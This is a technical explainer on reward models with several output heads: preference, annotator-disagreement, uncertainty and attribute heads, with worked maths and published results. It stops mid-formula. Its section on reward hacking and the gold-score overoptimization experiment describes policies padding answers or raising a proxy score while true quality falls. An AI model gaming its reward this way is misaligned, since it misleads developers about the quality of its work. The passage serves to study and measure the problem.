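# Reward models with several output heads: preference, disagreement, uncertainty and calibration

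## What a reward model does and why one score is not enough

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on human or machine judgements, then use its scores to train a language model to produce higher-scoring answers. The reward model is usually a language model itself. Its transformer, called the backbone, turns the text into a vector of features, and a small output layer, called the head, turns that vector into the score. Most reward models have a single head, but some have several on the same backbone, so one pass over the text yields a preference score along with other outputs, such as a prediction of how much people would disagree about the answer, an estimate of the model's own uncertainty, or ratings for correctness and length.

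### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reward models come from a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps: collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model to them, and training a language model against the reward model.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers, at OpenAI, showed hired annotators two summaries of the same post and asked which was better, gathering about 65,000 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests. To speed up the work, the researchers had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs). The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

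To fit the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already summarise and added a randomly initialised layer with one output. Scores and choices then need a rule to connect them, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

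$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

If the two scores are equal, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13.

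The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction by $e^5$, which cancels. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert makes the same point for any constant. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. So a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and a recipe that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 1. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged 0.

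What remains is to train the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Without a brake the policy can drift towards text unlike anything the annotators compared, where the score is worth little. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

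$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The log ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why the penalty is called the "KL penalty". It keeps some variety in the answers and keeps them close to the kind of text that the reward model saw in training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used $\beta = 0.05$ in most runs and 0.0325 with larger reward models. At 0.05, an answer that is 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model (a log ratio of about 10) gets a penalty of 0.5. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the textbook,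 that many developers now switch the penalty off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

Three methods of optimising against the score are common in the literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an additional network to estimate how much better each token (a word or piece of a word) turned out than expected, and clips its updates so that the policy cannot change much at once. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use that network. Instead, it samples a group of answers to one prompt and calculates how many of the group's standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the group's mean. Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights, but samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

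### What a 60/40 vote leaves out

Suppose 100 people compare two eulogies, A and B, and 60 of them choose A. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the scores. The average loss per vote is

$$L(\Delta) = -0.6\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta)-0.6$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta)=0.6$, which gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405.$$

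This calculation uses only the vote share, and very different audiences can produce the same share. Perhaps A contains a joke about the dead man that 60 readers love and 40 find offensive, and each would give the same verdict if asked again tomorrow. Or perhaps A and B differ by a few words, and every reader is close to indifferent, picking A with probability 0.6. The fitted difference is 0.405 in both cases.

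Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a formal version of this ambiguity. They derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a population of annotators who each have a fixed bias and always choose consistently, so that all the randomness lies in who happens to answer. They then remark that the same formula follows if the randomness lies in each comparison instead. (Their derivation spreads the biases smoothly, where the eulogy example has two blocs, but a fit to the votes on one pair recovers the share either way.)

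A developer would want the policy to behave differently in these two situations. With the joke, a policy that learns to write A will upset two readers in five, so it might do better to ask about the tone first. It hardly matters which text the policy writes when the two are nearly identical.

Better data could separate them. If each person were asked twice, members of the firm camps would repeat their answers, while indifferent readers would agree with their own earlier answer only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). Asking how strongly people prefer A would also work. But preference datasets rarely keep such information. Sun and colleagues note that an answer typically appears in just one comparison. Where annotators do grade the strength of a preference, the most common practice, according to Lambert, is to reduce the grade to "chosen" and "rejected". A second head needs labels that contain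 the missing information, because one fitted to the same votes would learn no more than the preference head.

Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model for picking good answers only has to put them in the right order, which any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This holds for best-of-n, where doubling every score leaves the same answer on top. But other uses depend on the size of the scores. Doubling them while keeping $\beta$ fixed changes the optimal policy exactly as halving $\beta$ would, and a developer who wants to add the score to another output has to know what a one-point difference means. Even a correct order reflects only the average vote, and whether that is enough depends on whether the developer minds upsetting the 40 in the minority.

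### Uncertainty, calibration and reward hacking

Both eulogy cases are examples of aleatoric uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the labels themselves. The split would still be about 60/40 after ten thousand more votes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A reward model trained only on English chat has high epistemic uncertainty about Finnish legal letters, which training on Finnish comparisons would reduce. Its scores for two such letters might also happen to differ by 0.405 because of how it extrapolates, even though its training data contained no votes on such letters. The same score difference can therefore reflect disagreement among voters, general indifference or the model's lack of knowledge.

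A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives A a 60% chance on each of a thousand pairs, annotators should choose A on roughly 600 of them. Accuracy does not measure calibration. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues matched the choices of annotators from their training set 72.4% of the time and those of annotators outside it 69.6% of the time, but both figures would be the same whether the models had given the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.51 or 0.99 on every pair. Even a calibrated model's single score cannot distinguish the joke from the near-identical texts, because a prediction of 60% is perfectly calibrated for both.

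Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to represent falls. For example, a policy may pad its answers because longer answers won most of the training comparisons, even though readers like the padded answers less. Longer answers are not always a sign of hacking. The summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, and people preferred the largest policy's summaries to human-written ones. Controlling for length lowered that preference rate by about 5 points, to around 65%, so most of the gain did not come from length.

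### The gold-score experiment

To observe reward hacking as it happens, a researcher has to measure true quality repeatedly during optimisation, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy, by PPO or best-of-n, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score throughout.

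The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty) depend on the proxy's size and data. The best-of-n formula peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where selecting by the proxy is no better than picking an answer at random. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its prediction at $n = 60{,}000$. The KL divergence for best-of-n depends only on n and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so these two values of n correspond to about 6 and 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

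Larger proxy reward models and more data gave better gold scores. In the PPO runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

They also ask whether plain noise could explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise. Then a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Each extra proxy point raises the expected gold score by $\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$ points, or half a point if the variances are equal. Such noise flattens the curve but never turns it downwards, so the observed fall needs noise with a different distribution, or systematic errors that optimisation selects for. An uncertainty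 estimate that is the same for every answer would leave the ranking unchanged, so a useful uncertainty head has to give higher estimates for the particular answers that the proxy overrates.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best attainable gold score grows roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only about 40% over this 500-fold increase in data. They also tried noisy labels, drawing each one at random with its Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of them. The gold score still followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with a slightly looser fit. The experiment varies something close to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although those terms are not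 the paper's. The random draws add aleatoric uncertainty to every label, and additional comparisons reduce the proxy's epistemic uncertainty about the gold score.

A single gold model represents only one set of preferences, which limits what this design can show about multi-headed models. Even the randomly drawn labels of Aouad and colleagues imitate the indifferent readers of the eulogies, not two camps that disagree. Gold scores can therefore test whether an output helps against limited knowledge, but they can hardly test whether it captures disagreement between people. The gold model is also a reward model with its own faults, so a policy that scores well on it might still produce responses that people dislike.

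### Outputs a designer might add

Some of the data for training further outputs has existed since the early experiments. Ouyang and colleagues also had annotators rate each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and mark whether it made things up, failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators rate summaries separately for coverage, accuracy and coherence. Both teams used these ratings to evaluate their policies, but their reward models still returned a single score. A designer can add several kinds of output to the same backbone, and each can be well or badly calibrated.

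| Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Preference score | Which of these answers would more annotators choose? |
| Predicted annotator disagreement | How far apart would different people's judgements of this answer be? |
| The reward model's own uncertainty | Did the training data hold enough similar text for this score to be reliable? |
| Ratings of separate properties | Is the answer correct, does it follow the instruction, and how long is it? |

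## How several heads share one transformer

All the heads on a backbone compute their outputs from the same feature vector, so extra outputs add little computation, but no head can use information that the vector lacks.

### One forward pass

The prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ enter the backbone as one text. Each layer computes a vector for every token, and the length of these vectors is the model's width. In most language models, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole answer. Most reward models therefore use the final layer's vector at the last token, written $h$ below. An alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens. *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which trains a reward model to score several answers in one pass, compared the two and found almost no difference (64.8% for the last token and 64.6%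 for the average, over six benchmarks).

A linear preference head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r = w_r^\top h + b_r.$$

The constant $b_r$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so some designs leave it out. To rate $k$ properties, a head needs one weight vector for each, and these form the columns of a matrix $W_a$:

$$\hat a = W_a^\top h + b_a, \qquad \hat a \in \mathbb{R}^k.$$

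Training usually minimises the squared difference between these predictions and the annotators' ratings. When developers merge datasets, an answer may have a rating for correctness but none for coherence, so they leave the missing ratings out of the loss.

A variance head needs a positive output, which a linear formula does not guarantee. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, put two linear heads on a language model, one for the mean of the reward and one for its variance, and pass the second through a function called softplus:

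$$\mu = w_\mu^\top h, \qquad s^2 = \operatorname{softplus}(w_v^\top h), \qquad \operatorname{softplus}(z)=\ln(1+e^z).$$

An exponential also works. Fang and colleagues switch to one in their proofs because it lets the head predict the logarithm of the standard deviation, which can be any number. Softplus and the exponential are nearly equal for very negative inputs (both give 0.0067 at $z=-5$), but the exponential grows much faster for large ones. At $z=5$ softplus gives 5.007 and the exponential gives 148, so an exponential can give a few unusual answers very large variances.

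Where annotators choose from a fixed scale, the head can predict a probability for each of the $C$ levels:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{u_c^\top h + b_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{u_j^\top h + b_j}}.$$

A classification head's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's level. Such a head can put half of the probability on 1 and half on 5, whereas a head trained with squared error would output 3, the same as for an answer that everyone rated 3. This distinction is lost if the developer keeps only the most probable level. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a reward model for the questions that reviewers ask about research papers, with one classification head each for effort, evidence and grounding. The model takes the most probable level from each head and adds them up, so a level with a probability of 51% counts as much as one with 99%.

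### What the heads cost

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, gives the dimensions of a typical example. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights in 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a single scalar head. Ten linear heads with one output each would add

$$10 \times (4096+1) = 40{,}970$$

weights, about 0.0005% of the total. At two bytes per weight they occupy 82 kilobytes, and the backbone occupies 16 gigabytes. The difference in computation is larger still. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 8 trillion for a text of 500 tokens. The heads run only once, on the last token, which takes about 82,000 operations. Ten separate reward models would need ten passes and 160 gigabytes.

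Heads with a hidden layer have more weights. A head with 1,024 hidden units has about 4.2 million, and ten of them would add half a percent to the model's size. The heads in *IntelliAsk* are small transformers that together take about 300 megabytes of GPU memory. This is still a small fraction of the memory the backbone uses, so the number of weights rarely limits how many heads a designer can attach.

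### The shape of a head and the state of the backbone

A linear head computes a weighted sum of the backbone's features. Suppose that jokes improve a birthday speech but spoil a legal letter, and that the backbone has one feature for "contains a joke" and another for "formal document", each $+1$ or $-1$. The right score is minus their product, which no weighted sum of the two features can produce. A hidden layer in the head can compute the product. The backbone can also compute it if training updates the backbone's weights, and then a linear head is enough.

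*You Only Judge Once* compared linear and nonlinear heads on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model whose backbone could adapt during training. The linear head averaged 64.0%, and the nonlinear heads ranged from 60.5% to 64.8%, depending on the function applied in the hidden layer. *IntelliAsk* found a much larger effect from replacing ordinary nonlinear heads with small transformers, which raised the mean score by 6 to 7 points. The gain was about the same whether the backbone was frozen or trainable, and switching between the two changed the mean by only 1 or 2 points. Each comparison used a single task, so neither is enough to show which design is better in general.

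Freezing the backbone does have one exact consequence. Let $L_j$ be the loss of head $j$, $w_j$ its weights and $\lambda_j$ its loss weight. The joint objective is

$$L = \sum_j \lambda_j L_j(w_j; h).$$

With a frozen backbone, $h$ cannot change. If the heads also share no weights, each term of the loss depends only on its own $w_j$. The best weights for one head are then the same whether it trains alone or with nine others, and changing the loss weights does not affect them as long as the loss weights stay positive. Developers can also compute the features once and store them. At two bytes per number, 4,096 features take 8 kilobytes, so the features for half a million answers fit into about 4 gigabytes.

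The drawback of a frozen backbone is that its features must already contain what each head needs. A trainable backbone can learn new features, but then every head's loss changes the vector that all the others use. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a preference head and an attribute head together with a shared backbone in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. The earlier ODIN model likewise learned separate outputs for quality and length.

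Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between freezing the backbone and training all of it. It keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, the thin matrices have about 524,000 weights, 3% of the original's 16.8 million. One set of adapters shared by all the heads behaves like a trainable backbone with less freedom. A separate set for each head would prevent interference, but the heads could no longer share a single pass, because their features would differ from the first adapted layer onwards. With adapters in all 32 layers, ten heads need ten passes. If only the top four layers have adapters, the model computes $28 + 10\times 4 = 68$ layers instead of 32, a little over twice the work.

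Training in stages offers some protection without that drawback. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, first trains a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head together with the backbone. It then freezes all three and trains a final head that turns the two scores into one preference score, so the preference labels used in this second stage cannot alter the two attribute scores.

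### ArmoRM and its gating layer

The reference design for attribute heads is ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model). *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. Many preference datasets began as ratings, which are usually reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" labels. After that reduction, a pair rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3, so ArmoRM learns from the ratings themselves.

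ArmoRM's backbone is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained with the Bradley-Terry method. The researchers froze the backbone, stored its features and used ordinary linear regression on a CPU to fit a linear layer to ratings from eight datasets. The layer has 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

Nineteen numbers do not rank answers, and a fixed weighted sum would treat every request alike. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little when it asks for help with algebra. ArmoRM therefore has a gating layer, a small network that computes the weights from the prompt:

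$$g = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(h_{\text{prompt}})\big), \qquad R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i\, r_i'.$$

Here $h_{\text{prompt}}$ is the final layer's vector at the last token of the prompt, and $r_i'$ is the $i$-th rating after a correction for length. The softmax makes the weights non-negative and makes them sum to 1. The same forward pass that processes the answer also produces the prompt's vector, which is identical for every answer to that prompt because the prompt comes first. An answer therefore cannot change the weights used to compute its own score, although in a longer conversation the policy's earlier answers are part of the prompt. With three hidden layers of 1,024 units, the gate has about 6.3 million parameters, roughly 80 times as many as the 19 attribute outputs combined.

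The correction for length is necessary because most of the ratings rise with verbosity, and a gate with non-negative weights cannot subtract it again. Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract it beforehand:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}},$$

choosing each $\lambda_i$ so that $r_i'$ has no correlation with $r_{\text{verbose}}$ on a reference dataset. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation the solution is the slope of a regression line, $\lambda_i = \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}})/\mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})$. They used rank correlation instead, on a dataset called UltraFeedback. Suppose $\lambda_i$ is 0.5 for helpfulness. An answer with helpfulness 4 and verbosity 3 drops to 2.5, and a shorter one with helpfulness 3.5 and verbosity 1 drops to 3.0 and overtakes it. The correlation vanishes only over the reference data as a whole. Within one kind of request, length may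 still raise the score or may now lower it, and the subtraction also removes any real merit that tends to come with length, such as completeness.

The researchers trained the gate with everything else frozen, using the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets and multiplying $R$ by a learned scale that starts at 100. The scale matters because the differences in $R$ are tiny. A difference of 0.05 corresponds to a preference probability of 51% without the scale and 99% with a scale of 100. *reward-lens* measured typical differences between two answers of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for the Skywork model, so swapping one model for the other without adjusting the KL penalty will produce a very different policy.

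ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. The gain came mainly from reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat comparisons (76.8 against 65.1). ArmoRM did slightly worse on easier chat. But ArmoRM also had more training data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the heads and the gate.

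Newer benchmarks are less favourable to ArmoRM. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, tested many reward models on five of them. ArmoRM averaged 62.3, compared with 64.3 for FsfairX, the single-score model that they treat as having the same backbone. ArmoRM was clearly ahead only on RewardBench 2.

### Attribute models since ArmoRM

Wang, He and colleagues kept ArmoRM's 19 attributes and frozen backbone but replaced the linear layer with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. In training, they add random noise to the annotators' ratings, and the head learns to predict the noise from the noisy ratings and $h$. To score an answer, the head starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which yields one plausible set of 19 ratings. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution of ratings, and the score is the mean over samples and attributes.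 The backbone still runs once, but the head runs 640 times, because each step needs one evaluation with $h$ and one without. On the second version of RewardBench, accuracy rose from 56.5% with one sample to 65.6% with 32.

The diffusion model averaged 66.2 on the same benchmarks, 3.9 points above ArmoRM. Wang, He and colleagues attribute this lead to the head alone, but the aggregation also changed, since their model takes a plain average of the attributes while ArmoRM uses a trained gate. Much of the lead also comes from one benchmark, RMB (78.0 against 64.6), and without it the average advantage is 2.0 points. Backbone and data can matter far more than the head. In the same comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a single-score model of similar size, averaged 76.9.

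Other recent designs differ mostly in which outputs they combine.

| Reward model | Heads | Backbone while the heads train |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Preference score; ratings such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity | Trained |
| *Pragma-VL*, 2026 (staged version) | Helpfulness; harmlessness; preference score computed from both | Trained, then frozen for the last head |
| *IntelliAsk*, 2026 | Classification of effort, evidence and grounding | Frozen in the main version |
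| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | Mean and variance of the reward | Trained |
| Wang, He and colleagues, 2026 | One diffusion head for 19 attributes | Frozen |

### One answer at a time, or two

All of these models can score each answer on its own. A pairwise model instead takes two answers as input and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. It can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which single scores cannot. Wang, Xiong and colleagues list a pairwise model built on Llama 3 8B at 85.7 on RewardBench, 2.1 points above the Bradley-Terry model of the same size. However, pairwise models need more computation. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 passes over longer texts, while scoring each answer separately takes 16.

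For disagreement, the choice affects what a model can express at all. The Gaussian reward model of Fang and colleagues computes the probability of preferring A to B from two numbers per answer:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula adds the two variances, which is correct only if people's judgements of A and B vary independently.

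Suppose two camps of 50 readers each rate three eulogies. A contains a joke, and the first camp rates the eulogy $+1$ while the second rates it $-1$. B is the same text with one clumsy sentence repaired, so everyone rates it 0.1 higher than A. C has a different joke, and the first camp rates this eulogy $-0.9$ while the second rates it $+1.1$.

| | First camp | Second camp | Mean | Standard deviation | Votes against A |
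|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 1 | |
| B | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 to 0 |
| C | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 50 to 50 |

B and C have the same mean and the same standard deviation. They even have the same full set of ratings, 50 of 1.1 and 50 of $-0.9$. Yet B beats A unanimously and C splits the readers in half. The Gaussian formula gives 53% for both. The missing quantity is the covariance, since

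$$\mathrm{Var}(U_A-U_B)=s_A^2+s_B^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(U_A,U_B),$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the ratings that the same randomly chosen reader gives to A and B. This variance is 0 for A and B and 4 for A and C. No head that describes each answer's spread of ratings separately can recover it, however detailed the description.

One remedy is a small head that takes both feature vectors, $h_A$ and $h_B$, after two ordinary passes. It has to be nonlinear. A linear head on the two vectors computes $u^\top h_A + v^\top h_B$, which is again one number for each answer, added together. Another remedy is a separate preference head for each camp. If the camps are equally large and their heads have weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the variance of the difference is

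$$\tfrac14\big[(\theta_1-\theta_2)^\top(h_A-h_B)\big]^2,$$

which gives 0 and 4 in the example. These are still outputs for single answers, but they record which readers liked what.

### One head for each group of annotators

The difficulty with group heads is that a small group supplies few comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, address it by placing a shared linear layer between the backbone and the group outputs. For group $u$ the reward is

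$$r_u(x,y) = h^\top B\, w_u,$$

where $B$ has $K$ columns, which everyone's comparisons help to fit, and $w_u$ holds the group's own $K$ mixing weights. If both groups value correctness, the majority's comparisons can teach the model what correctness looks like, and the minority's few comparisons only have to determine how much it counts. The method requires knowing, or first estimating, which group each annotator belongs to.

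Mukherjee and colleagues compare the shared layer with MaxMin-RLHF, which fits each group's reward model from that group's data alone. Both methods then train the policy to raise the reward of the worst-off group. In their analysis, the error bound for separate models is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's own number of comparisons, while the bound for the shared layer depends in the same way on the total number. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, using the total instead of the group's own number lowers the bound by a factor of ten.

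However, this kind of gain requires the shared layer to restrict the model, and with two groups and $K \geq 2$ it does not. One column of $B$ can hold the majority's weights and another the minority's, which reproduces two separate heads exactly. The experiments used two groups with $K=2$ or $K=16$, so any advantage there must come from training, in which both groups' comparisons adjust the same layer.

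These experiments represent each group with a scoring formula. In a test on film reviews, the majority's formula rewards brevity, while the minority's formula weights positive sentiment at 70% and brevity at 30%. When the minority's share was 1%, the policy trained on the shared layer reached a mean minority score of 0.687, compared with 0.590 for MaxMin-RLHF and 0.808 for a policy trained on the true formulas. It stayed ahead of MaxMin-RLHF at every minority share up to 20%.

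On school mathematics problems, both groups want correct answers, but the majority prefers short ones and the minority prefers detailed explanations in a Socratic style. The shared layer helped while the minority was small and hurt once it was larger:

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
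| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The entries are mean minority scores, and training on the true formulas gave 0.415. We would expect a crossover if sharing helps a group with scarce data but hurts one with enough of its own. But the scores for MaxMin-RLHF do not rise steadily with the minority's share, so the exact position of the crossover means little. In a third test, on dialogue, the score of a 1% minority rose slightly, from $-0.038$ to 0.017, while the majority's mean score fell from $-0.119$ to $-0.329$. All the reward models in these tests came from the GPT-2 family and are far smaller than the 8-billion-parameter backbones above.

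## Heads that predict annotator disagreement

The groups in those experiments were scoring formulas, so the researchers knew in advance how they differed. To see where real people disagree, a developer needs several judgements of the same answers, but published preference datasets usually contain only one combined label per pair.

### How often people disagree, and why

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual judgements behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who trained preference and attribute heads together.) MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, four annotators chose an answer or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated both answers for helpfulness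 from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these ratings into preferences by subtraction, counting a difference of 1 as slight and anything larger as significant.

A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. Annotators on both sides had a significant preference in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement.

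The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they agreed on the causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
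| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53, so people could easily disagree about which was better. Even disagreements over errors are not all due to carelessness, because two annotators can notice the same mistake and weigh it differently. But this explanation of the disagreement depends on the researchers' own reading of the pairs. Asking the same annotators again would test more directly whether their tastes are stable.

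Ordinary reward models score many of these pairs as if people agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers. The gap averaged 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie. It averaged 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on the most sharply divided ones. A policy trained on such scores is rewarded almost as strongly for taking one side of a split as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

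### A mean and a variance for each answer

The Gaussian reward model of the previous section goes back to a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed for paired comparisons in 1927. If a randomly chosen reader's ratings of A and B are normal and independent, their difference is also normal, with mean $\mu_A-\mu_B$ and variance $s_A^2+s_B^2$. The reader prefers A when the difference is positive, and the Gaussian formula gives the probability of that.

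The Bradley-Terry formula also follows from treating ratings as random, but the randomness has the same shape and size for every answer (a slightly skewed Gumbel distribution). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) goes further than Thurstone by having the model learn a whole distribution over quality levels, with Bradley-Terry as a special case.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used Thurstone's formula to train reward models with a mean and a variance for each answer. The loss for one comparison is

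$$L=-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{chosen}}-\mu_{\text{rejected}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{chosen}}^2+s_{\text{rejected}}^2}}\right).$$

They also tried a categorical version, which predicts probabilities for a set of evenly spaced ratings. It then adds up the probability of every combination in which the chosen answer has the higher rating, counting ties as half. In both versions, the spread is a form of aleatoric uncertainty. It represents what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they had.

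Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a toy problem. Each alternative is a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and every comparison comes with a hidden coin toss. An alternative below 0.8 is worth $a$. One at 0.8 or above is worth $2a$ if the coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails. An alternative at 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, more than one at 0.75, but it beats the alternatives below 0.8 only when the coin shows heads. Against a random opponent, it wins 50% of the time, while the alternative at 0.75 wins 85% of the time. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks alternatives by this average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count, so it puts 0.75 above 0.9. Their distributional model gave high variances to the alternatives above 0.8, which would at least warn a developer that a hidden factor affects the ranking there.

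For a test on language, they used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half of the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and the other half which is more harmless. The reward model does not see which question the annotator answered. As a measure of hidden context they computed

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

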